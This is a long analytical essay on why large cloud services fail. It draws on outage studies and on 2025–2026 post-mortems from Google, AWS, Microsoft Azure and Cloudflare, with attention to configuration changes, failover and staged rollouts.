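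### 597 outages in the news

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, used public reports to study outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Facebook, Netflix, Dropbox and Amazon's rented servers. For each service and each month from January 2009 to December 2015, they searched the web for the service's name, the word "outage" and the date, and read the first 30 results. This gave them 1,247 news articles and post-mortems describing 597 unplanned outages. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage and labelled its causes.

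The sample includes only outages serious enough for someone to report publicly. Short outages are often missing, and services that announce their own outages are over-represented. One social network averaged 23 outages a year, most of them known from its press releases. If that average covers all seven years, it accounts for about 160 of the 597 outages.

In an average year, 25 of the 32 services had more than 8.8 hours of outage, which put them below 99.9% availability. Two were below 99%, worse than the 99.6% in Gray's example of a well-managed conventional system of the 1980s. The comparison is a little unfair to the cloud services, because an outage of one essential feature, such as login, counts as an outage of the whole service. But only 69% of the outages had a reported duration, so the real totals were higher.

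| Label | Outages | Share of all 340 labels | Share of the 242 outages with a known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 54 | 16% | 22% |
| Network | 52 | 15% | 21% |
| Bug | 51 | 15% | 21% |
| Configuration | 34 | 10% | 14% |
| Load | 31 | 9% | 13% |
| Failure of another service | 28 | 8% | 12% |
| Power | 21 | 6% | 9% |
| Security attack | 17 | 5% | 7% |
| Human | 14 | 4% | 6% |
| Storage | 13 | 4% | 5% |
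| Server | 11 | 3% | 5% |
| Natural disaster | 9 | 3% | 4% |
| Other hardware | 5 | 1% | 2% |
| No known cause | 355 | | |

The percentages in the third column are from Gunawi and colleagues. They are shares of labels rather than of outages, since an outage can have several labels. In a 2014 Microsoft Azure outage, for example, an operator did not follow the upgrade procedure and switched on a setting for one kind of storage server, although it had been tested on another kind. The setting exposed a bug in the servers where it was switched on. The table lists this outage under upgrade, configuration, human and bug.

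The reports gave no cause for 355 of the 597 outages (59%). Upgrades therefore contributed to between 54 (9%) and 409 (69%) of the outages. The missing causes probably differ from the known ones, because companies are more likely to publish a full post-mortem after a large outage than after a small one. The top three labels are only three outages apart, so their order is not meaningful.

The labels also describe different kinds of thing. "Network" is a place where something failed, "upgrade" is something that people were doing, and "bug" is a type of fault. Thirteen outages have both the network and the upgrade label. It is more informative to ask how many outages involved either an upgrade or a configuration problem, which the published counts of label pairs make possible:

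```
upgrade label            54
configuration label    + 34
both labels            −  7
                       = 81 of 242 outages with a known cause (33%)
```

### Why "human" is only 4%

Gray attributed 42% of Tandem's outages to administration, and operators caused 19% to 36% of the service failures at the three Internet services of the early 2000s. Most of the fall from those figures to 4% comes from how causes were labelled rather than from real progress.

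Gunawi and colleagues attached a label only if a report gave concrete grounds for it. If a company blamed "a configuration problem", the outage got only the configuration label, because either an operator or a bug could have produced the wrong setting. The "human" label therefore covers only outages that a report explicitly blamed on somebody's mistake. Nine of these 14 outages also have the configuration label and five have the upgrade label.

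Gray's 42% included maintenance and configuration as well as operators' day-to-day work. Combining the human, upgrade and configuration labels in the same way gives 82 to 86 outages, or about 35% of those with a known cause. The exact number depends on how many outages have all three labels. The 35% includes some outages that Gray would have blamed on software. In January 2014, for instance, a bug at Google generated a corrupt configuration and sent it to live services. Even so, 35% is a much better figure than 4% to compare with Gray's 42%.

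Automation has probably reduced operators' mistakes too, but it also changes how mistakes are classified. Dropbox had an outage in January 2014 because a buggy upgrade script reinstalled machines that were in use and held active data. If an operator had done the same thing by hand, it would have counted as human error. A person wrote the script, so the main difference is that the mistake was made earlier. A script can also repeat a mistake on many machines before anyone notices.

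### Detection, failover and backup

Cloud services duplicate their servers, networks, power supplies and often whole data centres. Gunawi and colleagues studied why these services still had outages, and concluded that redundancy masks a failure only if the service detects it, failover works, and the backup is in working order when the load arrives. If each of these conditions held 99 times in 100, independently of the others, redundancy would mask about 97% of failures, and a service with 1,000 component failures a year would still have about 30 outages.

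In February 2008, a year before the study period begins, a surge of requests to check users' identities overloaded Amazon's storage service. These checks need a lot of computing because they involve cryptography. Amazon failed to detect the problem because it was monitoring the number of requests to read and write data, but not the number of identity checks.

BlackBerry's messaging network had a backup for a critical switch, but in October 2011 the failover to the backup did not work. A failover can also cause trouble when it works as designed. When Google moved one of its services to another data centre in September 2014, the caches there (fast memory for frequently used data) were empty. Requests that the caches would normally have answered went to the database, causing a sudden spike in its load.

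Google also had an outage in March 2014 in which the backups themselves were unavailable. The service kept three replicas of its data, and a write succeeded only if a majority confirmed it. One replica was unreachable because of a storage fault and another because of a cut fibre, so the service could not complete any writes. The two failures were independent and happened to coincide, which is the kind of event that the calculation for mirrored discs covers.

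Amazon had a common-cause failure in October 2012. After one server failed, several storage servers that could no longer communicate with it began to leak memory, meaning they kept claiming memory without releasing it. A separate bug prevented Amazon's monitoring software from detecting the leak. The storage service eventually crashed, and so did the rented servers that depended on it.

Tandem's backups often survived a bug because their processors were in different states. Amazon's storage servers were all in the same state because none of them could reach the failed server, so moving work from one to another would not have helped. Gunawi and colleagues found the same pattern in other outages. In one, certificates expired on many storage servers, and in another, a network device and its backup had the same memory bug.

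### Recovery storms

Attempts to recover from a fault sometimes cause most of the damage. In September 2010, Facebook changed a configuration value. The new value was correct, but every client machine that read it treated it as invalid and tried to fix the problem by querying the database for it again. So many simultaneous queries overwhelmed the database, and the clients kept it overloaded by retrying when their queries failed.

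When a single machine repeats a failed request, it does little harm and often succeeds, but thousands of machines repeating the same request can keep a service down long after the original problem has gone. Gunawi and colleagues call this a recovery storm. AT&T's switches made each other fail in much the same way in 1990 by returning to service.

Failover can also start a storm by moving work from failed servers to healthy ones. If ten servers each run at 80% of capacity and two fail, the other eight have to run at 100%. If a third then fails under the strain, the remaining seven would have to run at 114% and would probably fail too. Spare capacity protects the service until the extra load exceeds it, after which every failure makes the next one more likely. At one service in the study, a bug crashed some of the servers, and the healthy ones could not handle the traffic redirected to them.

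A service can fail again soon after it returns, because users have been waiting to reconnect. At least one service went down a second time when millions of them did so at once. This is a much larger version of the backlog that Gray described after a restart.

Gunawi and colleagues give many examples of failed detection, failover and backup but do not count them, so their study cannot show which of the three is weakest. Providers' internal records partly fill this gap.

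### Google's networks

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analyses all 103 post-mortems that Google wrote about large network failures over two years. The failures affected the networks inside data centres, the network that carries traffic between data centres, and the network that connects them to users. Staff from the teams involved wrote each post-mortem together, and engineers confirmed the causes by reproducing at least part of the failure. Google also has a policy of not assigning blame, which gives staff less reason to hide their mistakes than Tandem's customers had.

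Nearly 70 of the 103 failures happened while staff were carrying out a planned operation on the same part of the network, such as installing software, upgrading a router or replacing a component. Software bugs contributed to nearly 35 failures, some of which also happened during planned operations.

Govindan and colleagues point out that an operation in progress isn't necessarily the cause of a failure. If staff were always working on every part of the network, every failure would coincide with an operation. But Google scheduled 58 operations in a typical week. If each had lasted eight hours, about as long as a slow router upgrade, about three would have been in progress at any moment across a worldwide network. Few failures would then have coincided by chance with an operation on the same part of the network, so most of the nearly 70 that did coincide with one were probably related to the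 work.

Gray had no figure like the 58 operations a week when he weighed the risk of installing a fix. At that rate, Google carried out about 6,000 operations in two years, which would mean one recorded failure for roughly every 90 operations. Govindan and colleagues warn against this calculation because both counts are too low. Google writes no post-mortem when an earlier failure recurs, and the 58 leaves out some automated operations. The missing failures make the estimated failure rate too low and the missing operations make it too high, so the true rate could be well above or below one in 90.

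Govindan and colleagues also divided the failures among the hardware that forwards traffic, the software that controls it, and the operations that staff carry out, and found that no group dominated. If a cable failed during maintenance that should have been safe, they counted it as a hardware failure. The same post-mortems therefore support both the claim that two thirds of failures happened during a change and the claim that changes were one of three roughly equal causes.

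Google keeps several replicas of the software that controls its networks, with automatic failover. Failures of all the replicas at once were nevertheless "not uncommon". One large failure began with routine electrical work on a site that had three replicas:

1. Staff switched off one of the routers that connected the replicas, in order to re-cable its power supply. Another router was supposed to take over without anyone noticing.
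2. The takeover was slower than the replicas expected. Two of them lost contact, each concluded that the other was dead, and both took charge.
3. A monitoring script noticed that there were two masters and resolved the conflict. Because of a bug, the new master had the wrong information about the state of the switches.
4. The switches received wrong instructions and all traffic through the site was lost.
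5. Traffic moved to another of Google's networks, which did not have enough capacity and began to drop data.

No hardware had broken. Failure detection marked a healthy replica as dead, failover then installed a faulty master, and the backup network was too small. A single outage can thus involve all three weaknesses that Gunawi and colleagues describe.

In another case, an automated script upgraded the control software on all four blocks of a large router. The script's designers had worked out the right order for disconnecting and reconnecting the physical links, but Google had since introduced a new way of grouping links that needed a slightly different order, and nobody had updated the script. After the upgrade, the connections did not come back and the whole data centre was cut off. Because all four blocks had been upgraded in the same way, none could take over from the others.

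Google responded partly by limiting how much a single mistake can affect. It divides large routers into sections with separate control software. It tries new software on as few as 0.1% of the switches in a small cluster and waits days before each wider release. After a mistyped pattern took hundreds of devices out of service instead of the intended two, Google began to require two lists for such changes, one of devices to remove and one of devices to keep. The software does not proceed if the lists conflict.

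Google also buys devices from two manufacturers and has separate teams write control systems for its long-distance networks, so that one bug is less likely to affect everything. This adds complexity, since staff have to learn different procedures for different equipment and sometimes follow the wrong ones.

Gray had advised customers to change a working system as little as possible. Govindan and colleagues recommend continuous small changes, which they admit is counter-intuitive. A network that has to grow can't avoid change, and a small change is easier to test and reverse than a large one. Govindan and colleagues report that Google's availability improved while its networks grew many times over. This improvement can't be confirmed from the post-mortems, because they leave out recurrences, but the recommendation is consistent with Gray's concern about major releases, which bundle many untried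 changes.

### The bugs behind incidents at Azure

Liu, Lu and colleagues examined Microsoft Azure's high-severity incidents in *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019). Over six months of 2018, software bugs caused 112 of these incidents, about 40%. Not all of the high-severity incidents affected customers outside Microsoft.

Of the 112 bug incidents, 31% involved bugs in how the software dealt with failures. Some components reported an error that no other program could handle. Others hung without the fault-detection software detecting it, or corrupted data without any check catching it. Undetected hangs and silent corruption, which a fail-fast design is meant to prevent, made up 46% of this group, or about one in seven of all the bug incidents.

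In 35% of the cases where error handlers caused trouble, they ignored an error report. In another 35% they overreacted to one, and in the rest the handler itself had a bug. Fault-handling code was a substantial source of faults, as it was in the telephone switches Kuhn studied.

Another 21% of the incidents came from mismatched data formats. For example, a service was changed to return a "not found" error instead of an empty list when a search found nothing. The new response was reasonable, but programs written for the old one broke. All but one of these incidents involved several processes or machines. Testing the changed program by itself would probably not have revealed the problem, since the fault lay in the combination of old and new software. A second copy of the same two programs would have failed in the same way.

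Timing bugs accounted for 13%, close to the 14% that Lee and Iyer found among faults in Tandem's operating system in 1991. Many of Azure's timing bugs involved several machines competing to change stored data, such as a configuration or a database table. Retrying may not clear these faults, because the wrong data are still there.

Staff ended 56% of the incidents without correcting the faulty code. Most often they changed the program's environment, by restarting the program, moving its work elsewhere or adding machines. They could also return to an earlier version or repair the data by hand. Restoring service was therefore often a separate task from finding and fixing the bug. The 56% can't be read as the share of bugs that were Heisenbugs, because returning to an earlier version or repairing data can also restore service when the cause is a Bohrbug.

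Liu and colleagues found very few mistakes in configuration files, which seems to contradict most of the evidence from other services. They credit Microsoft's tools with catching many such mistakes before release. The company also tests for timing bugs, injects faults and checks network configurations automatically. But the breakdown covers only incidents that Microsoft attributed to software bugs. If its staff classed a wrong setting as another kind of problem, the incident would be among the 60% that the breakdown leaves out.

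### What stopped Microsoft Teams

Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, studied every kind of cause behind 152 high-severity incidents in Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and meeting program. According to Satarin's talk on the paper (2023), they excluded about 35% of incidents because the post-mortems were incomplete. The counts below are calculated from the percentages he gives.

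| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the code | 41 | 27% |
| Failure of another service | 25 | 16% |
| Infrastructure | 24 | 16% |
| Deployment error | 20 | 13% |
| Configuration bug | 19 | 13% |
| Database or network | 16 | 11% |
| Authentication failure | 7 | 5% |

Deployment errors and configuration bugs together caused 39 incidents, or 26%. Adding code bugs, which must all have been introduced in some release, brings the total to 80, or 53%. The share of incidents caused by change could therefore be a quarter or a half, depending on whether a bug released a year before it caused an incident counts as a change. Google's figure of two thirds measures something different, the share of incidents that occurred while work was in progress.

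Staff ended 34 incidents with a rollback, which undoes a recent change. This was the most common remedy, and it ended nearly half of the incidents caused by configuration bugs, which suggests that most of the faulty settings were new. Only 32 incidents (21%) ended with a direct fix to the code or configuration, and these fixes took significantly longer than rollbacks.

Monitoring failed in 55 of the study's 152 incidents, or 36%. In 16 of these the monitoring software had a bug, in 26 there was no suitable monitor or the monitor lacked the necessary data, and in the other 13 the problem was undetectable or lay outside the service. Monitoring worked in 79 incidents, and the records were unclear about the remaining 18.

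So in at least half of the incidents, something went wrong after detection, or there was no healthy copy to take over. Better monitoring alone could not have prevented these incidents. The figures do not measure how often monitoring fails in general, because a problem that the system detected and masked at once would rarely have become a high-severity incident. But missed detection is clearly common at Microsoft. Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023) studied close to a thousand incidents, from more than 300 of the company's services, after which staff had listed repairs to monitoring.

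Listing a single cause per incident makes a table simpler but loses the combinations that Gunawi and colleagues tried to preserve. In *AutoARTS*, a study of how Azure's staff label their post-mortems, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue that a single root cause is inadequate and that labelling by hand is error-prone. If a deployment exposes a bug that monitoring misses, the table for Teams can list either the deployment or the bug, but not both.

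### The record in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now have far more public incident reports than they had in 2016. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a collection for testing software that diagnoses incidents, contains 950 reports, of which 911 (96%) give a cause, compared with 40% in the study by Gunawi and colleagues. This difference is poor evidence that providers have become more open, because the later collection brings together detailed reports from five systems, while the earlier study started from outages in the news and used whatever information was available.

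The mix of companies also makes the collection unsuitable for estimating how common each cause is. Atlassian, which makes project management software, supplied 429 of the 950 reports, or 45%. Google's cloud and office services supplied 257, GitHub 144 and Azure 120. A count of causes across all the reports would mostly reflect Atlassian's systems and the way its staff write reports. The collection includes no reports from Amazon, whose outages have affected many other companies.

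*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) uses Microsoft's internal records to compare its AI services with its other cloud services. Studies based on internal records have better information about each incident than those based on public reports, but each covers only one company.

The broadest recent source is the *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025), which covers various periods between 2007 and 2024. It combines providers' status pages, user complaints to outage-tracking websites, and the number of people connected to online games. A sudden drop in players shows that a game has failed, even if its operator doesn't report the failure.

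Providers and users often disagree about what counts as a failure. In the comparison by Talluri and colleagues, users noticed four of GitHub's five officially reported major failures and two of Amazon's four. Many minor failures on the status pages matched no user complaints. GitHub once began investigating a failure at 04:06 UTC, when most of its users were asleep or had finished work, and complaints arrived only as people in Europe woke up. If GitHub had fixed the problem sooner, few users would have known about it.

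The timing of failures in the archive provides some evidence about causes that does not depend on anyone's explanation. Recent web and cloud services failed more often on weekdays than at weekends, with peaks from Tuesday to Thursday, whereas failures in an older collection were spread evenly over the week. Talluri and colleagues suspect that new software is responsible, because engineers avoid releasing it just before a weekend, while hardware does not wear out faster in midweek.

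Load could also explain part of the pattern. People use many of these services for work, so demand is presumably higher on weekdays. Two game services in the archive failed more towards the end of the week, when more people play. The weekly pattern is consistent with releases causing many failures, but it isn't enough to distinguish the effect of releases from that of heavy use.

The archive contains much less information on explicit causes. Talluri and colleagues had three language models extract information from the providers' reports and vote on the answer, but used them only for items on which they were more than 70% accurate. The team analysed causes by hand, and only for 2020, which suggests that the models did not reach even 70% accuracy on causes. Amazon gave a cause for only 2.1% of its failures, so the analysis covers just Azure and Google. These two providers stated no cause for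 122 (46%) of the roughly 267 failures analysed. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026) attempts a similar extraction task.

Among failures with a known cause, configuration errors were the most common cause, followed by overload and network problems. Even if configuration errors caused half of these failures, their share of all failures could be anything from about a quarter to 70%, depending on what caused the 122 failures with no known cause. The ranking is also six years old, although the archive's other data continue to 2024.

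Cloud providers divide the world into regions, each with its own data centres, and customers who need high availability keep replicas in more than one. Failures confined to a single region had several leading causes, including configuration errors, overload and broken machines, but configuration errors were by far the most common cause of failures that affected several regions. This result is harder to dismiss as an accident of reporting. A provider can send the same wrong setting to every region within minutes, while a broken machine or an overloaded data centre is in one place.

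## One faulty change delivered to every copy

Every replica of a cloud service needs current settings, such as which customers may use it and which traffic to block, so providers have built systems that copy a new setting to all their data centres within seconds or minutes. In 2025 Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare each had a large outage after such a system distributed data that the receiving software could not handle. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a longer outage in which no bad setting spread.

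The main evidence comes from the companies' own post-mortems. Outsiders can't check most of the details, although the companies admit some embarrassing mistakes.

### A blank field in every region

Requests from customers' programs to Google Cloud pass through Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded a quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied every change in these databases to all regions almost instantly.

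Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full report on the outage of 12 June 2025:

1. On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. Nothing went wrong, because the new code ran only if a policy called for it, and none did yet.
2. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases. Every region had a copy within seconds.
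3. In each region, Service Control read the policy and ran the new code for the first time. The code had no instructions for a missing value, so the program crashed.
4. Each copy restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google had released the new code region by region, but this tested it only with old policies. AT&T's switches had also run their new software for a month before the conditions that triggered its fault arose. The fault at Google was a Bohrbug, so retrying would not help, nor would moving the work to another region, where the same code would read the same blank fields. Google had deliberately removed the kind of difference between copies that had often kept Tandem's backups from failing.

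Google's engineers began working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new check had an off switch, which was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and had reached all regions after 40. People could hardly have responded much faster, but the bad policy had spread to all regions within seconds.

Smaller regions recovered first. In some of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Google had not programmed them to wait a random and increasing time between attempts. Staff had to limit the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and the region us-central1 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Customers heard nothing from Google for about an hour because the outage had also taken down its status page.

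Google's first summary, as reposted in thenote.app's *RESOLVED* (2025), gives the outage's duration as three hours. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) gives 7 hours 27 minutes, counting until Google marked the incident as resolved. Three hours is the better figure for the main failure, though some products took longer to recover.

Google froze all changes to Service Control and promised to distribute global data in steps, with time between steps to detect problems. It also promised to put new code behind feature flags, which are settings that turn a feature on for a few projects or regions at a time. Google says that a flag would have exposed this fault in staging, its trial environment. It would have done so only if someone had tried a policy with blank fields there, but it would at least have confined the first crash to one region.

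Google also wants Service Control to "fail open", meaning that requests go through when a check cannot run. This would do little harm if a quota check failed, since a few customers may briefly use more than their share, but it would be dangerous for permission checks because strangers could get at customers' data. This is presumably one reason Google promised to split Service Control into separate modules.

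### Two processes and one address record

Many of AWS's own services depend on its database, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the Internet's directory, which translates names into numerical addresses. The right addresses change constantly as AWS adds machines and removes broken ones. A program called the Planner therefore makes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and another called the Enactor writes these plans into the directory. AWS ran three independent Enactors in three separate groups of data centres, so that updates would continue if one failed.

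AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of the Enactors interfered with each other in Northern Virginia, shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to update a series of addresses. It was unusually slow, because it had to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile issued many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of these and quickly updated every address.
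3. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. The fast Enactor began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. One of these was the old plan that now governed the main address, so the directory entry became empty.
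5. With that plan gone, the records were inconsistent and none of the Enactors could apply another one.

Every plan had been valid when the Planner made it, and nobody had just released new code or settings. A race condition that had been in the software all along caused the outage, and it could occur only because AWS ran more than one Enactor. AWS had replicated the Enactor, but all the copies wrote to the same record. The third Enactor could not help because it could not apply a plan either.

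A retry could not clear this timing bug because the bug had left lasting damage in stored data. If the Enactor had repeated its age check in the same step as each update, the old plan could not have replaced the new one. A clean-up that first looked for plans still in use would also have prevented the outage. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the bug and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

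Engineers found the empty entry after 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours 37 minutes after the start. The outage then went on for almost another twelve hours:

- EC2, the service that rents out servers, has to renew a lease on each physical machine every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do this. Many leases had expired. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 had so many to renew that they timed out before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several things before they limited incoming work and restarted the machines that managed the leases, which solved the problem by 5:28 a.m.
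- A backlog of network settings had built up by then, so new servers started without working connections.
- AWS's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, tested these half-connected servers. The tests alternately failed and succeeded, so the load balancers kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. This overloaded the testing system and set off automatic failovers, which removed still more capacity. Engineers stopped the resulting connection errors at 9:36 a.m. by turning automatic failover off.

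AWS says the outage ended at 2:20 p.m., after 14 and a half hours, though it did not restore the last database clusters of another service, Redshift, until early the next morning. The race itself had little to do with the length of the outage, because a different fault that made DynamoDB unreachable for two and a half hours would probably have had much the same aftermath. Several of AWS's remedies address this aftermath, including a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed tests and a regular test of how EC2 recovers its leases.

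The separation between regions worked fairly well. Servers already running in Northern Virginia kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use them, although the copies were slow to synchronise with Virginia. But Redshift customers in every region who used a certain kind of login could not run queries for an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift use a system in Virginia regardless of the customer's region.

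AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but then a system that holds account information began returning invalid responses, and the site blocked legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to work without that system if it failed to respond, but had not allowed for wrong responses, which fail-fast design is supposed to prevent.

### Tests that finished before the crash

Microsoft's Azure Front Door is a network of more than 200 locations that receives Internet traffic for customers' websites and for many of Microsoft's own services. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla explain in *Azure Front Door* (2025) that Microsoft already sent customers' settings out in stages. Settings moved to the next stage only if the servers in the current stage stayed within strict limits on errors and delays. After a complete rollout, the new settings became the "last known good" copy, which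 the system used for automatic rollback.

On 29 October 2025 these precautions failed. Two versions of Microsoft's control software processed a series of changes to a customer's settings and produced data that the servers could not handle safely. Each server reported success as soon as it had loaded the new settings. The crash came later, when servers cleared the old settings from memory. By then the new settings had passed the tests at every stage, reached the whole network and replaced the last known good copy, so an automatic rollback would have restored the settings that caused the crash.

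Front Door normally sends traffic to another site when one fails, but the other sites had the same settings. Recovery was slow because the crashed process controlled everything on its server, and reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations took about four and a half hours. According to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), the outage lasted from 15:41 to 00:05 UTC, or 8 hours 24 minutes. InfoQ (2025) rounds this up to nearly nine hours.

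Front Door had an earlier, smaller outage on 9 October. The protection system had correctly blocked some incompatible data, but engineers bypassed the protection during a manual clean-up, and the data spread far enough to disrupt service in parts of Europe and Africa.

Microsoft has since made the servers finish all their processing before they report success. According to Tiwari and colleagues, this exposes bad data within ten seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the waits between them. Customers' changes then took about 45 minutes to reach the whole network, up from 5 to 10. Microsoft later reported that this work was complete and that it expected servers to recover from a typical crash in under a second.

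### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. A separate file lists the features the model uses. A database query produced this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare immediately sent it to all its servers so that the filter could keep up with attackers.

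On 18 November 2025 staff changed the access permissions on the database. The query did not specify which part of the database to search, and under the new permissions it returned duplicate entries. The software that read the file had room for 200 features. When it received more than that, it stopped with an error, and so did the customers' traffic that passed through it. (The numbers that Cloudflare (2025) gives don't quite fit together. The file normally had about 60 features, so it would have had to more than triple to exceed 200, but the post-mortem describes it only as more than doubling.)

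Staff were changing the permissions gradually, one part of the database at a time. This didn't limit the damage, because any part they had already changed could supply the file for the whole network. It also made the cause harder to find. The file was good or bad depending on which part had run the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time.

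Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 UTC and sent out an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, just over three hours after the trouble began, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, gives two hours and ten minutes for the main failure, which does not match the times in the post-mortem.

Seventeen days later, another setting interrupted 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handled (Cloudflare, 2025). In response to a serious security hole in React, a widely used framework for building websites, the company was gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer so that its filters could inspect bigger requests. An internal testing tool did not support the new size. Staff did not need the tool then, so they switched it off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. They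 had never used that kind of switch on that kind of rule before, and doing so triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. They reversed the change, ending the outage after 25 minutes.

Cloudflare describes both changes as part of urgent security work, but urgency explains the November outage better than the December one. The urgent change in December was the larger buffer, which Cloudflare was sending out gradually. Only the switch for the testing tool went everywhere at once, apparently because staff thought it harmless. A few weeks earlier, Cloudflare had included "more global kill switches" among its planned remedies for the November outage.

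The two outages were also a small, accidental test of running different programs for the same task. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one written in another programming language. In November the new version returned errors. The old one kept working but scored every visitor as a bot, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people. In December the old version failed and the new one was unaffected. Having a second program helped in December, but in November both programs failed, in different ways. This is roughly what one would expect from the experiments with N-version programming.

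### An update that restarted both copies

On 30 September 2026, an Azure outage that involved no bad setting affected network gateways, including the ExpressRoute gateways that connect companies' own networks to Azure over private lines. The gateways have redundant copies, which Microsoft updates one at a time so that another can carry the traffic.

Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage that began after a temporary pause on operating system updates for a group of gateways expired. A large number of updates resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways all requested their configurations from a shared control system. An earlier change had made the control system slower at answering these requests, and it could not keep up. The update system also classified restarted gateways as healthy before they had their configurations and routes, so it went on to update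 the other copy of each. This left some customers with no connection through either of their two gateways.

After about 30 minutes of failed requests, these gateways fell back on locally stored configurations, and their connections returned. Management functions for several network services remained unreliable until Microsoft reversed the change that had slowed the control system. The whole outage lasted 5 hours 45 minutes, and Microsoft lists 33 affected regions.

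Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare had all responded to their 2025 outages by temporarily freezing changes. The gateway outage shows a risk of such freezes, because postponed changes pile up and may all arrive when the freeze ends, so Gray's dilemma over change applies to pauses too. Microsoft planned, by the end of October 2026, to make paused updates resume in stages, but did not expect to finish the better health checks until March 2027.

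### Seconds to spread, minutes to notice

| Outage | What the copies received or shared | Time to reach them | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 12 June 2025 | a policy with blank fields | seconds | about 3 hours |
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | one address record, left empty | no spread needed | 14.5 hours |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | incompatible customer settings | normally 5–10 minutes | 8.4 hours |
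| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | an oversized file | new file every 5 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | a switch for a testing tool | seconds | 25 minutes |
| Azure gateways, 30 September 2026 | an overloaded control system | region by region | 5.8 hours |

If one system delivers settings to every replica, the replicas share a component. Suppose a provider has 40 regions, and its configuration system delivers a fatal setting to all of them once in five years. The provider will have a worldwide outage about once in five years. Having 80 regions wouldn't make these outages rarer, because every region would still receive the same setting at the same moment and fail.

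This explains the Google and Cloudflare outages well. It also explains the Front Door outage, although that change was released in stages, which went by too quickly to catch the crash. It does not explain the AWS outage, because distributing changes more slowly would not have stopped two Enactors from racing to update one record. Like the others, AWS had automation that could write to something every machine in the region depended on, with too little checking when it did so.

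Several of the companies also relied on the failed service to make repairs. Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching the tools they needed because these were behind Cloudflare's own security products. Customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings because the login page used another Cloudflare product that was down. AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before it could proceed with the recovery. Cloudflare has since built alternative ways into 18 key services, and over 200 of its staff practised using them in April 2026.

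### Staged rollout and urgent changes

In a staged rollout, a change goes to a small share of the replicas, and continues only if they stay healthy. Suppose a bad change would stop every replica that receives it. If Google's 40 minutes is the time needed to disable it everywhere, and a 1% stage needs ten minutes for monitoring to notice and five to reverse the change, the damage compares as follows:

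```
all at once:  100% of replicas × 40 minutes        = 40 minutes of full outage
in stages:      1% of replicas × (10 + 5) minutes  = 0.15 minutes, or 9 seconds
```

Releasing a change in stages can greatly reduce the harm from a fault, but only if the fault appears during an early stage. Front Door's settings caused a crash only after they had passed every test. Google's code went through all the regions without ever running. A small stage may also include no server on which the fault can appear. If one server in 1,000 has the combination of settings that triggers it, a first stage of 100 servers has only about a 10% chance of including one. Larger stages and longer waits catch more faults, but they expose more customers and delay every good change.

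Delay matters most for security. A rule that blocks an attack does not protect a server that has not received it, so a 45-minute staged rollout leaves some customers exposed for most of that time. Kill switches must also arrive quickly, because they are meant to end outages quickly. Google's off switch had to reach every region at once, or almost at once, to be effective.

Companies differ widely in how quickly they deliver such data. Cloudflare refreshed its bot file every few minutes and sent it everywhere. Microsoft updates Front Door's attack signatures and lists of suspicious addresses daily, in stages that take more than 12 hours. The data are not quite the same, but the gap suggests that some of the speed comes from habit rather than need. Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

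A sensible compromise would be a faster staged rollout for the few changes that need it, with stages lasting a minute or two instead of hours. Even a two-minute first stage would probably have caught both the blank policy at Google and Cloudflare's December switch, since both caused errors almost at once. But the faster rollout has to be limited to those few changes, or staff will use it for whatever seems harmless.

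Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, with automatic monitoring and rollback, through a new system called Snapstone. It believes that the completed work would have prevented both of its 2025 outages. That claim is credible, but Front Door had an outage despite its own staged system, so Cloudflare's changes may not prevent the next one.

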